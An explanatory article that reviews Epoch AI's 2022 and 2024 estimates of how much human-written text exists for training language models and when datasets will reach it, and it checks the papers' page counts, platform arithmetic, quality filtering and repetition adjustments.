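# How Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimate the stock of human-written text

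## What the two papers measure, and the first estimate of 2022

A large language model learns by predicting text, and its developers collect as much text as they can, including books, scientific papers, computer code and, above all, web pages. People wrote nearly all of this text, and they write at a limited rate. Pablo Villalobos and five co-authors at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in machine learning, have twice estimated how much human-written text exists and when training datasets will be as large as the whole supply.

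*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gave the first estimate in November 2022, and *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) summarised it on Epoch's website. The same six people then rewrote the paper almost from scratch. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) announced the new results in June 2024, and *Position* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) presented them in July at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The team posted the rewrite as a new version of the 2022 preprint and kept its main title, so a citation dated 2022 can refer to either of two texts with quite different numbers.

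Villalobos and his five co-authors, Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim, Tamay Besiroglu, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho, all belonged to Epoch's founding team. Villalobos studied mathematics and computer science in Madrid and worked as a software engineer before joining. He has since left Epoch, and GovAI, an AI governance organisation, now lists him on its page *Pablo Villalobos* as a research scholar working on threat modelling.

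### Why the supply of text matters

Villalobos and colleagues' concern came from scaling laws, the formulas that relate a language model's performance to its size and the amount of text used to train it. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Text is measured in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones and average about 0.8 of an English word. Under the scaling law they use, published by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, a fixed amount of computation gives the best performance at around 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters should therefore train on about 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so this model would require about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. A developer with a hundred times more computing power should train a model about ten times larger, which needs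 about ten times more text.

Developers had been finding that text without much trouble. Epoch AI's database of notable models lists about 11 billion data points (words or tokens, depending on the entry) for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, 370 billion for GPT-3 in 2020 and 4.9 trillion for GPT-4 in 2023. Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, on the scaling-law view, around half of the recent improvement in language models came from training on more data. The blogger nostalgebraist had already argued in the essay *chinchilla's wild implications* that data would soon become the bottleneck. Epoch could use its database of past training datasets to estimate when that would happen.

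### The argument both papers share

The two papers compare the supply of text with the demand for it. The supply is the stock of text. The raw stock is the estimated number of tokens in a body of text. The effective stock, which appears only in the 2024 paper, adjusts the raw stock by removing text too poor to train on and then giving credit for using the rest more than once. The demand is dataset size, the number of distinct tokens in a training dataset. Developers sometimes train on the same dataset several times, and each full pass is called an epoch. Repeated passes don't increase dataset size, so five epochs over a trillion tokens still count as a dataset of one trillion.

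The stock grows slowly because it depends on how many people are online and how much each of them writes. Datasets have grown much faster. The papers forecast when datasets will become as large as the stock if both trends continue. The 2022 paper calls this exhausting the data, which is a little misleading, since training on a text doesn't use it up. It means that a single training run would need the whole stock, so the next, larger run could not find proportionally more text.

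A simplified version of the calculation fits on one line. Let the stock be *S* today and grow by a factor *g* each year, and let the largest dataset be *D* and grow by a factor *G*. They meet after *t* years, where

$$t = \frac{\log(S/D)}{\log(G/g)}$$

Because the date depends on the logarithm of *S*, even large errors in the stock move it only modestly. Suppose datasets double every year relative to the stock. If the true stock is ten times the estimate, full use comes 3.3 years later than predicted. If datasets grow by a factor of 1.5 a year relative to the stock, the delay is 5.7 years. So a rough count of the world's text can still give a usable date, provided the growth of datasets is reasonably well known.

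The counts are rough, so the authors give uncertain inputs a range instead of a single value. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for every input from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and a 90% confidence interval is the band that contains 90% of the results. The 2022 dates come with 90% intervals. The 2024 paper mostly uses 95% intervals, but its headline forecast of 2026 to 2032 is an 80% interval. Many of the input ranges are the authors' own judgements, so these intervals mainly express how unsure the authors were, unlike the margin of error in an opinion poll.

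### Five counts of ordinary text

The 2022 paper sorted language data into two classes: a small "high-quality" stock of the kind found in books, papers and code, and a "low-quality" stock of ordinary text of every kind, good and bad. (The caption on the paper's table of results for ordinary text wrongly says "high-quality".) No single method for counting ordinary text seemed reliable, so Villalobos and colleagues built five models and combined them, still using the word as the unit.

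| Model | Main assumptions | Median stock, trillions of words |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded speech | 5,000–20,000 words per person per day, 0.5–50% of them digitally recorded | about 150,000 |
| Internet users | 10,000–100,000 words per user per year | about 2,000 |
| Popular platforms | YouTube, Twitter and blogs produce 5–40% of all internet text | about 440 |
| Indexed websites | tens of billions of pages, 500–50,000 words each | about 220 |
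| Common Crawl | 5–10 terabytes of compressed text a month, half of it new | about 100 |
| All five combined | | about 740 (range 70 to 70,000) |

The speech model is the outlier, and it covers far more than writing. It estimates how many words people speak or write, and what share of them passes through a digital device, as in a phone call, text message or video meeting. The daily word count is fairly solid, since the authors cite a study that found an average of about 16,000 words a day. The recorded share is close to a pure guess, ranging from 0.5% to 50%. Multiplying the lowest inputs gives about 9,000 recorded words per person per year, and multiplying the highest gives about 3.7 million, yet the paper's range runs from 160,000 to 2.6 million. We would expect the bottom to be that high if the simulation treated every share between 0.5% and 50% as equally likely, because very few draws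 would land near 0.5%. If the authors had instead spread the guess evenly over factors of ten, so that a share between 0.5% and 5% was as likely as one between 5% and 50%, the middle of the range would have been around 180,000 words, close to its current bottom.

To estimate how much text internet users produce each year, the authors multiplied world population, the fraction of people online, and the number of words an average user writes in a year, which they held constant. They then summed the years to get the stock. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the words per user, which they defend with two small calculations. A professional writer can finish a 100,000-word book in half a year, and someone who sends five ten-word text messages a day writes almost 20,000 words a year. The second example is a strange choice, since the model is meant to describe text uploaded to the internet and most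 text messages are private. If private messages don't count, it is much less obvious that the average user writes even 10,000 words a year.

The platform model starts from published activity figures. YouTube receives about 500 hours of video a minute, which the authors convert to between 0.13 and 1.3 trillion spoken words a year. Blogs add 0.2 to 2 trillion. Twitter supplies most of the total, at 2 to 20 trillion, but that figure looks too high. The stated inputs, 500 million tweets a day at 10 to 50 words each, give 1.8 to 9.1 trillion words a year, so the upper end is about double what it should be. The assumed tweet length was also high, since the 2024 version puts the average tweet at about seven tokens, or five to six words.

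They then divided the sum by the share of the internet that these platforms might represent, anywhere from 5% to 40%, and got 8.9 to 110 trillion words a year for the internet as a whole. Combining all the lowest inputs and all the highest inputs would have given a wider range, 6 to 470 trillion, but the extremes rarely coincide in the simulation's random draws. The median stock of 440 trillion words is roughly 14 years of output at the middle of the yearly range, so supply grows slowly relative to the stock, by about 7% with one more year of writing.

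The remaining two models count text that someone has already gathered or listed. Common Crawl is a free public archive of web pages and the source of most open training datasets. Its monthly releases had held 5 to 10 terabytes of compressed text for four years, and Villalobos and colleagues assumed that half of each release was new, which gives 8 to 44 trillion new words a year. For indexed websites, the pages that search engines list, they multiplied an outside estimate of tens of billions of pages by a guess at the length of a page. The two results are within about a factor of two of each other, but this agreement is weaker support than it might seem, because Common Crawl's pages are largely a subset of the indexed ones and the assumed page length alone varies by a factor of a hundred.

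### Reading a thousandfold range

The combined estimate had a median of 740 trillion words, with a range from 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion. The largest language dataset Epoch knew of at the time held just under 2 trillion words, so datasets could grow about 400-fold before reaching the median.

The range is wide largely because it combines counts of different things. The four models of online text have medians between 100 and 2,000 trillion words, and only the speech model can explain why the range reaches 70,000 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues interpret the range in terms of how much text different groups could access. One very rich company, such as Google, could probably get about 100 trillion words. All the big technology companies together hold something like 1,000 trillion. To reach the upper part of the range, humanity would have to work together for several years to record its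 calls, messages and meetings, which few people would accept today. The lower part of the range therefore seems much more relevant than the top when interpreting the forecast dates for an actual developer.

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways. One continued the historical growth of datasets, and the other used a forecast of available computing power to calculate the dataset size that the scaling law would recommend. Growth is slower under the second method because, they explain, an abnormally large increase in computing power had driven the historical trend, and they did not expect that to last. Datasets reach the stock of ordinary text in 2032 (90% interval 2028 to 2039) under the historical trend, and at a median date of 2040 (2034 to 2048) under the computing-power forecast. Under both projections, the high-quality stock runs out before 2026.

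Under the historical trend, a thousandfold range in the stock became an interval of about 11 years, because the projected exhaustion date depends on the logarithm of the stock. The choice of demand projection alone moved the median by eight years. The paper's conclusion rounds the result to "between 2030 and 2040", while the website summary gives 2030 to 2050, which fits the computed intervals better.

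Villalobos and colleagues called their own assumptions "unrealistic", and they did not predict that progress would stop in 2032. They had assumed that trends in the use and production of data would continue, and that nobody would find major ways of learning more from less data. They expected people to find some, because unlabelled text had never been scarce before and researchers had had little reason to use it sparingly. A few methods already learned more from less, such as models that look up passages in a database while they work, and EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from very little experience. The estimate also left out synthetic data (text that models generate), learned filters that might extract good text from poor sources, and economic responses to scarcity. When Villalobos and colleagues polled some of Epoch's staff on whether a lack of data would significantly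 slow the growth of training compute by 2040, the geometric mean of the answers was about 20%. That is low compared with median dates of 2032 and 2040, and it shows how little weight they put on the extrapolation alone.

In the 2024 paper, Villalobos and colleagues kept the argument but replaced most of the measurements. They counted tokens instead of words (740 trillion words would be about 925 trillion tokens). They also replaced the two quality classes with a single effective stock, calculated by adjusting the amount of web text down for quality and up for repeated use. In 2022 they had forecast dates for images too, but they now limited the forecast to text, arguing that it is the main material for training the leading models and that images and video are easier to produce in bulk. They counted only public text, which excludes the phone calls and private messages that had greatly extended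 the first estimate.

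## Estimating the raw stock by counting pages and counting writers

In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues estimated the raw stock in two ways. For the main estimate, which they used in their forecast, they multiplied the number of pages on the indexed web by the average amount of text per page and got 510 trillion tokens. As a check, they multiplied the number of people online by the amount each person writes. This gave 3,100 trillion tokens, but that figure includes a lot of text that was never public.

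### Sizing Google's index with pivot words

Google publishes no regular count of the pages in its index. Van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder (2016), in *Estimating search engine index size variability*, showed how to infer one from ordinary searches. Google reports roughly how many pages contain a given word. If we also know what fraction of web pages contain that word, we can work out the total. The fraction comes from a reference corpus, a collection of web pages small enough to count completely. Suppose "are" appears on 250,000 of the corpus's 500,000 pages, and a search engine reports a million pages containing "are". Its index should then hold about two million pages. In general,

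$$N = h_w \times \frac{T}{d_w}$$

where *N* is the estimated size of the index, *h<sub>w</sub>* is the number of hits reported for the word *w*, *T* is the number of pages in the reference corpus, and *d<sub>w</sub>* is the number of those pages that contain *w*.

A single word gives an unreliable estimate because word frequencies differ between collections. Van den Bosch and colleagues therefore averaged the estimates from 28 "pivot words", which ranged from very common words like "and" to rare ones like "reticular". When they tested the method on collections of known size, it overestimated English Wikipedia by 3.6%, underestimated an archive of Reuters news by 7%, and overestimated a *New York Times* archive by 126%. An error of a factor of two is therefore quite possible when the reference corpus doesn't resemble the collection being measured.

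Villalobos and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100 pivot words, using RefinedWeb, a cleaned dataset of Common Crawl pages, as their reference corpus. The median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 to 1,200 billion. The interval reflects how much the estimates from different words disagree, but it doesn't account for errors that affect every word equally, such as Google inflating all its hit counts by the same factor.

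### From pages to tokens

The average page in Common Crawl held about 6,100 bytes of plain text in 2013 and 8,200 in 2021, and the authors used 7,000. They assumed 4 bytes per token, with a range of 2 to 5. Multiplying the central values gives

$$250\ \text{billion pages} \times \frac{7{,}000\ \text{bytes per page}}{4\ \text{bytes per token}} \approx 440\ \text{trillion tokens}$$

The published median is somewhat higher, at 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Lopsided input ranges probably explain the difference. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of 100 to 1,200 billion pages is about 350 billion, and the midpoint of 2 to 5 bytes per token is about 3.2. Either midpoint would raise the simulated result. The page count accounts for most of the final interval's width, since it alone varies by a factor of 12.

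The same calculation for Common Crawl starts from 75 billion unique web addresses and gives 130 trillion tokens (95% interval 100 to 260 trillion). The paper also describes Common Crawl as containing over 250 billion pages, which happens to match the estimate for Google's index, but that figure counts stored copies. The monthly crawls often capture the same address again, so Common Crawl's statistics separate first visits to an address from revisits and duplicates. In February 2023 Nagel (2023), in *Common Crawl*, reported 240 billion captured pages from 70 billion unique addresses, an average of more than three copies per address.

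We can compare the assumed amount of text per page with a direct measurement. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, extracted the text from everything Common Crawl had collected before 2023 and called the result DCLM-Pool. It contains 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens, so about 1,200 tokens per document. The inputs of the 2024 paper imply 1,750. Part of the gap may come from the extraction: Li and colleagues went back to the original HTML because Common Crawl's ready-made text files produced worse models, and their tool may also have discarded more menus and other clutter. At 1,200 tokens a page, the indexed web would hold 300 trillion tokens and Common Crawl 90 trillion. The first figure is comfortably inside the published interval, and the second is just below it. (DCLM-Pool's own total of 240 trillion doesn't contradict either, since it includes repeated captures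 of the same addresses.)

### Testing the page count

The hit counts are the weakest input. Search engines usually estimate them, because they stop searching the index once they find enough good results. Van den Bosch and colleagues sent the same 28 words to Google every day for almost nine years, and the estimated index swung between 2 and 49 billion pages. It fell below 2 billion in November 2014 and was back at almost 46 billion in early January. The estimates for individual words moved together, and 20 of the 24 system changes that Google announced coincided with a jump. Van den Bosch and colleagues concluded that they were mostly measuring real changes in the index. Even if they're right, a number that can fall by 95% and recover within weeks isn't a good measure of how much text people have written.

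Villalobos and colleagues took their hit counts from Google's programming interface, which returned about twice as many results as the ordinary search page. They say this is the main reason their estimate is so much higher than earlier ones. But doubling even the 2011 peak of 49 billion gives about 100 billion pages, and their estimate is 2.5 times that. Maurice de Kunder, who helped create the method, continued the daily measurements on the website *The size of the World Wide Web (The Internet)*. On 15 January 2025, when Google's data stopped arriving, his estimate was that the indexed web had at least 3.98 billion pages, about a sixtieth of the 2024 paper's figure. De Kunder's estimate is deliberately low because it subtracts a generous allowance for pages that Google and Bing share, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

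Testimony in the US government's antitrust case against Google provides evidence that doesn't depend on hit counts. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24* (2023), Pandu Nayak, a vice-president of search at Google, describes an index of "hundreds of billions of documents", chosen from trillions on the web, many of them spam. That afternoon, according to the court's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), a government lawyer suggested that the index had held about 400 billion documents in 2020, and Nayak replied, "I don't know the specific number, but maybe." Nayak's "hundreds of billions" fits 250 billion far better than 4 billion. With 400 billion pages, the indexed web would contain about 700 trillion tokens.

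Correcting for language could also raise the estimate. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, but by one outside estimate only 20% of web content is. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that using the lower share would multiply their total by 2.25. They don't discuss a related problem. RefinedWeb is an English-language dataset, so its word frequencies should mainly indicate how many English pages there are. If those make up 45% of Google's index, the whole index would be closer to 560 billion pages. That would more than double the stock, though it would still be within the published interval.

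Long documents are another source of undercounting, because Common Crawl doesn't keep large files whole. Until March 2025 it stored only the first mebibyte (about a million bytes) of each file. Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, measured the effect on 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl for which complete copies were also available. Common Crawl had cut short 23% of the documents, which held 63% of the text. Two widely used programs recovered only 11.4% and 1.4% of the text in the damaged files, mostly because a PDF with its end missing either won't open or opens without its contents. At the current limit of five mebibytes, the documents cut short would still hold 30% of the text.

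These losses barely change the total stock, although they are large for anyone who wants text from PDFs. PDFs made up 0.8% of the files in one 2023 crawl. If Google's index has the same share, it contains about 2 billion of them. Foppiano's data imply about 4,000 words per document, so these PDFs would hold around 10 trillion tokens, or 2% of the 510 trillion. Ordinary web pages are much shorter, and the old limit cut off only 2.2% of them.

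### How fast the indexed web grows

Villalobos and colleagues also needed a growth rate to project the stock forward. Google's index was little help because its estimated size had shown no steady growth for about a decade, even though more people were online and adding pages. They suggested that dead links might cancel out new pages, that Google might hold its index to a fixed size, or that both Google and Common Crawl might be missing growth outside the West.

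Nayak testified that the number of documents in the index had sometimes fallen because documents were getting larger and Google was storing more information about each one, so the same storage held fewer of them. This supports the idea of a size limit. A flat page count may therefore reflect how much storage Google chooses to pay for, even if the amount of text online is growing rapidly.

That left Villalobos and colleagues with rough proxies for growth. The number of internet users was growing by 2 to 4% a year. Internet traffic had grown by 24% in 2016, but they treated this as an upper bound because most traffic comes from people reading or watching things. Studies of dead links found that 2 to 16% break each year, so an index of constant size could hide new pages arriving at around 10% a year. But the number of tweets per user had been roughly flat, and double-digit growth would require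 the average person to keep writing more. They settled on 0 to 10% a year. Zero looks too low, since the average page has been gaining 2 to 4% more text each year, and the total could only stay flat if the number of pages shrank. At 10% a year, 510 trillion tokens in 2024 would become about 900 trillion by 2030.

### Counting the people who write

The other method is a more detailed version of the internet-user model from 2022. With 2024 as the reference year, the formula is

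$$S(y) = D_{2024}\int_{1950}^{y} \frac{H(x)\,\sigma\big(0.15(x-2016)\big)}{H(2024)\,\sigma\big(0.15(2024-2016)\big)}\,dx$$

Here *S(y)* is the stock in year *y*, *D*<sub>2024</sub> is the text people put online in 2024, and *H* is the world's population. The function σ gives the share of people online, an S-shaped curve that starts near zero and reaches 50% in 2016. The fraction is the number of users in each year divided by the number in 2024. Output per user is again constant, so half as many users write half as much.

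Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people wrote between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024 (*D*<sub>2024</sub>). The resulting stock is 3,100 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 1,900 to 5,200 trillion, or about ten and a half years of writing at the 2024 rate. This total includes everything ever written, including text that people or websites have since deleted.

Villalobos and colleagues checked the shape of the curve against monthly submissions to the discussion site Reddit. An exponential curve missed the slowdown in Reddit's growth, and an S-curve levelled off completely, while the product of the two fitted recent years much better. This is fairly weak support, because a curve that combines two others has more freedom to fit the data, and Reddit's growth is little evidence of whether the average internet user writes a constant amount. The check also doesn't show whether 180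 to 500 trillion tokens is the right level.

Divided among roughly 5 billion internet users, that level would be between 36,000 and 100,000 tokens per person a year, or about 80 to 220 words a day. This is in the upper part of the range the authors guessed for the average user in 2022, and like that guess, it is much easier to believe if private messages count.

Private messages dominate the platform figures behind the estimate. The yearly amounts in the paper's appendix add up to about 177 trillion tokens, close to the bottom of the 2024 range, and 165 trillion of those are from instant messaging. The 3,100 trillion figure therefore covers much more than the public text the paper sets out to measure. Villalobos and colleagues call it an upper bound on the indexed web, which is reasonable as a rough ceiling. But the listed platforms leave out news sites, shops, company pages and much else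 on the indexed web, so the two methods mostly cover different text and are a weak check on each other.

### Checking the platform figures

Several of the appendix's totals don't follow from the inputs printed beside them.

| Platform | Printed inputs | Total from those inputs, trillions of tokens a year | Printed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 3 billion users, each writing one 60-token post and five 26-token comments a month | 6.8 | 10 |
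| Instagram | 66,000 posts a minute, 8–16 tokens each | 0.3–0.6 | 0.8 |
| Twitter | 300 million users, 1.3 posts a day, 7 tokens each | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Reddit | 60,000 posts of 48 tokens and 500,000 comments of 21 tokens a day | 0.005 | 0.075 |
| Meta's messaging apps | 100 billion messages a day, 5.66 words each | 258 | 165 |

The messaging error matters most for the whole-web estimate. At 0.8 words per token, a message of 5.66 words is about 7.1 tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues multiplied by 0.8 instead of dividing and got 4.5. Correcting this adds 93 trillion tokens a year and raises the sum of the printed totals from 177 to about 270 trillion. The corrected sum is still within the range of 180 to 500 trillion, but if the bottom of that range came from the original sum, the bottom of the stock estimate should rise from 1,900 to about 2,800 trillion.

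For email, the appendix converts words to tokens correctly and estimates that unique emails contain about 625 trillion tokens a year, assuming that one email in ten is unique. This is more than the top of the range for all text uploaded in 2024, so the whole-web figure apparently leaves out most email. Including it would roughly triple the total.

The Reddit error is proportionally the largest, at a factor of 15, but it affects a separate estimate of how much text search engines can't reach. For that estimate, Villalobos and colleagues divided the accumulated text on each of four platforms by the platform's share of web traffic, then took the geometric mean of the results, which was 760 trillion tokens. Reddit is public, but they included it as a sanity check. Using the printed Reddit counts would cut the answer to about 370 trillion, and correcting the other three platforms as well would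 bring it to around 260 trillion. The daily counts may instead be the misprint, with the total about right. The text has a similar error for Instagram, where "100 million per year" should be per day.

Villalobos and colleagues say that these estimates should be accurate only to within an order of magnitude. The arithmetic errors don't take the combined results outside that margin, and they don't affect the forecast, which uses the indexed web. But the 95% interval for the whole web, 1,900 to 5,200 trillion, spans less than a factor of three, which is too narrow for inputs this rough. The whole-web figure is therefore not more certain than the indexed-web figure just because its interval is narrower.

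### Text written by AI

The internet-user model excludes text written by AI, but a count of web pages includes it. The difference hardly mattered for the 2024 estimate, when such text was still a small part of the web, but it matters more for growth after 2024.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, took 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl releases and ran the text through Pangram's AI-text detector. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%. In 2026, the rate was about 9% on .com addresses and around 1% on .edu and .gov.

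The 35% figure is less reliable than the 10%. According to Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10 to 15% of pages had a publication date that the researchers could read, and those pages aren't a random sample of the web. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and nearly all of those were presumably false alarms.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, found that about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, up from almost none in late 2022. They sampled pages from the Internet Archive by the month in which the archive first saved them. Pew's figure is also 35%, but it is an average over all dated pages since ChatGPT's release, including the early months when AI text was rare. If both figures are right, the share among the newest pages in 2026 is probably well above 35%.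 Both teams used detectors from Pangram, so their results are not fully independent. Dolezal and colleagues tested only the longest paragraph of each English page and dropped pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words, so their result may not hold for short posts or other languages.

Both studies count pages, and neither measures the share of tokens that comes from AI. Suppose, as a rough guide, that text on the indexed web grows by 10% a year and AI writes a third of the new text. Human-written text would then grow by a little under 7% a year. Treating every flagged page as AI text would overstate the loss, because some flagged pages are human writing that a model has edited. Text people wrote before November 2022 is unaffected, and much of it is already in archives such as Common Crawl, where developers can select it by crawl date.

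## From raw text to usable text: quality, duplicates and repetition

The 510 trillion tokens of the indexed web include spam, menus, lists of keywords and many copies of the same text. Villalobos and colleagues therefore had to estimate how many of them a developer would want to train on, and their answers in 2022 and 2024 differed greatly.

### The high-quality stock of 2022

In 2022 they called text high-quality if it had passed some human filter. Publishers choose which books to print, for example, and reviewers check scientific papers. Villalobos and colleagues counted three kinds of such text:

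| Source | Main inputs | Trillions of words |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 10–30 million e-books, averaged with an estimate from yearly publishing, 100,000 words each | 0.62–1.8 |
| Papers | up to 170 million papers, 6,000 words each | 0.6–1 |
| Code | 21–65 terabytes on GitHub, a quarter of it actual source code, 200 billion "words" per terabyte | 0.32–4.2 |

The published range for code doesn't follow from its inputs, which give about 1 to 3.3 trillion words. Its upper end, 4.2 trillion, matches what 21 terabytes would contain if all of it were source code.

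Books, papers and code made up 30 to 50% of the high-quality text in the training datasets of the time, so the authors divided the sum by that share. This gave a median of 9 trillion words (4.6 to 17 trillion), or about 11 trillion tokens. More than half of this stock was therefore text they hadn't counted, mostly web pages. They assumed that developers would keep mixing web text with curated text in the same proportions, so a shortage of books and papers would also limit how much web text anyone could use.

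They forecast that datasets would reach this size in mid-2024 if the historical trend continued, or in early 2024 according to the computing-power projection. The timing was about right, since Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 after training it on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. But models kept improving with larger datasets, so this size turned out not to be a limit.

A 2023 experiment had already contradicted the assumption about proportions. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) extracted 5 trillion tokens of English from Common Crawl, using simple rules to remove spam and repetitive pages and then removing duplicates. They trained identical small models on this text and on The Pile, a popular mixture of web pages, books, papers and other curated sources. Models with one billion parameters averaged 56.2% on six tasks when trained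 on RefinedWeb and 53.4% when trained on The Pile. With three billion parameters, the averages were 59.8% and 57.9%. Wikipedia and other well-known curated sites can't explain the result, because the researchers deliberately left them out of RefinedWeb. However, the tasks mostly test common sense and simple reasoning, so the result is weaker evidence that web pages can replace textbooks or papers for specialised knowledge.

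### How much web text is good enough?

In the 2024 paper, Villalobos and colleagues dropped the fixed proportions and applied a discount to the whole indexed web. They were 95% certain that developers could train on between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without significantly hurting performance. They based this range on RefinedWeb and one study of data pruning, but misreported both.

They say that filtering reduced RefinedWeb's source text by around 30%. According to Penedo and colleagues, the filters removed 50.8% of the English text, and filtering and deduplication together removed 75.4%. (The whole process discarded nearly 90% of Common Crawl's documents, but the largest step was dropping pages in other languages, which has nothing to do with quality.)

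Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, tested whether a model could do better with less text. They took 7.6 billion tokens of Common Crawl text that had already passed ordinary filters and had a larger model score each passage by its perplexity, a measure of how hard the text is to predict. They then trained new models on the most predictable, middle or least predictable passages. Training on the middle half worked best, improving the new model's perplexity on unseen text by 0.97% compared with training on everything. Training on the middle 30% improved it by 0.80%.

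Villalobos and colleagues take the low end of their range from this study, but they mistake a random sample for filtered text. They say ordinary filters cut the raw text to 20% of its original size and pruning then halved it to 10%. Marion and colleagues drew the 20% at random, because training on the full snapshot would have cost too much, so that figure doesn't measure quality. If we instead multiply the half of the text that survived RefinedWeb's filters by the 30 to 50% that Marion and colleagues kept, the usable share is 15 to 25%. The mistake matters less because this is still within the published range.

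A bigger problem is that the best share of the data to keep depends on the length of the training run. Marion and colleagues' main models had only 124 million parameters and processed 33 billion tokens regardless of the pruned dataset's size, so a model given the best half trained on it almost nine times. A developer who needs 15 trillion tokens can't be as selective.

Later datasets show the same trade-off. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, built FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion English tokens, then used a classifier to select the most educational 1.3 trillion. Models trained on this 9% did much better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, argued that such strict filtering suits short training runs but leaves too little distinct text for long ones. They sorted their own text into five quality levels. In runs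 of a trillion tokens, a model trained on their best text, supplemented with model-written questions and answers, scored 59.0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. A model trained on their full dataset scored 53.0, about the same as one trained on DCLM, a strictly filtered dataset with a quarter as much distinct text.

NVIDIA, where Su and colleagues work, has since used a fairly permissive cut-off. For its English web data, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training on the top three of the five quality levels, which held 70% of the tokens in the original Nemotron-CC. Rule-based filters had already removed some poor text, about a quarter in a test on 13 Common Crawl snapshots. Allowing for that, more than half of the deduplicated English text would still be in use, so even 40% may be too low for long training runs.

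### What repeated text is worth

The 2024 paper next multiplies the usable text by 3 to 5, because a model can learn more from a text by training on it again. This adjustment comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023). They trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and for up to 1,500 epochs, on subsets of a filtered web dataset. One model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens. Its loss, or prediction error, on unseen text was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens.

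To generalise from these runs, they assumed that each repetition is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Adding up the passes gives approximately

$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

where *U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and *D′* is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. The constant *R\** sets how fast repetition loses value. The best fit to 182 of the runs was 15.387756, which means that each pass is worth about 94% of the previous one. Four epochs are then worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and no amount of repetition can be worth more than 16.4.

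We can solve the formula for the number of epochs behind the credit. A threefold gain takes 3.1 epochs and a fivefold gain takes 5.6:

$$1 + R = 1 - 15.39\,\ln\!\left(1 - \frac{4}{15.39}\right) \approx 5.6$$

Villalobos and colleagues started with a possible gain of 3 to 15 times, then lowered the upper limit to 5 because a gain of 15 would need an impractical number of epochs. This was sensible, since by the formula it would take about 38 epochs.

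Even so, 5 is probably too high. In Muennighoff and colleagues' full scaling law, parameters also lose value when a model is too large for its unique text, and they do so faster than repeated tokens. If a developer repeats the text to get a fivefold gain and makes the model five times larger to match, their fit implies that the larger model is worth only 3.8 times the original number of parameters. They also tried a version in which only the data loses value, which is closer to how the 2024 paper uses the result. The best constant was then 2.9, so the gain could never exceed 3.9 times. This version fitted the runs less well, explaining 74% of the variation instead of 78%.

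The fit also leaves out most of the runs in which extra epochs made the model worse, because the formula can't represent that effect. And the largest runs processed 900 billion tokens, a small fraction of what Llama 3 used. Developers rely on the result anyway. In *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026) repeated their best sources up to four times to train a Tamil language model, citing earlier research on repetition without testing the limit themselves. The value of repetition may also depend on the type of model. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses the same formula to compare ordinary language models, which predict the next token, with diffusion models, which restore missing parts of a text, and finds that diffusion models perform better when data is scarce.

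### Multiplying through

Applying both adjustments to the median raw stock gives the effective stock, in trillions of tokens:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw stock (median) | 510 | 510 | 510 |
| Usable share | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Usable text, read once | 51 | 102 | 204 |
| Repetition credit | 3 | 3.9 | 5 |
| Effective stock | 153 | 395 | 1,020 |

The middle column uses the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale and reproduces the paper's figure of about 400 trillion. The two adjustments nearly cancel, because keeping a fifth of the text and then counting it almost four times leaves 77% of the raw stock. Since both adjustments are rough guesses, it is a coincidence that the effective stock is close to the raw stock, and it could easily have been a third as large or twice as large.

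Epoch AI's summary of the paper instead gives 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. It gives two reasons for the increase from the 2022 estimate of about 10 trillion. Filtered web text raised the estimate fivefold, and repetition raised it by another factor of 2 to 5. Together, these factors give only 100 to 250 trillion tokens, so they don't fully account for the 300 trillion.

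### Different addresses, same text

The usable share of 10 to 40% applies to deduplicated text, but the 510 trillion tokens were never deduplicated. Different pages can carry the same news report, licence or product description, and Villalobos and colleagues make no separate deduction for such duplicates.

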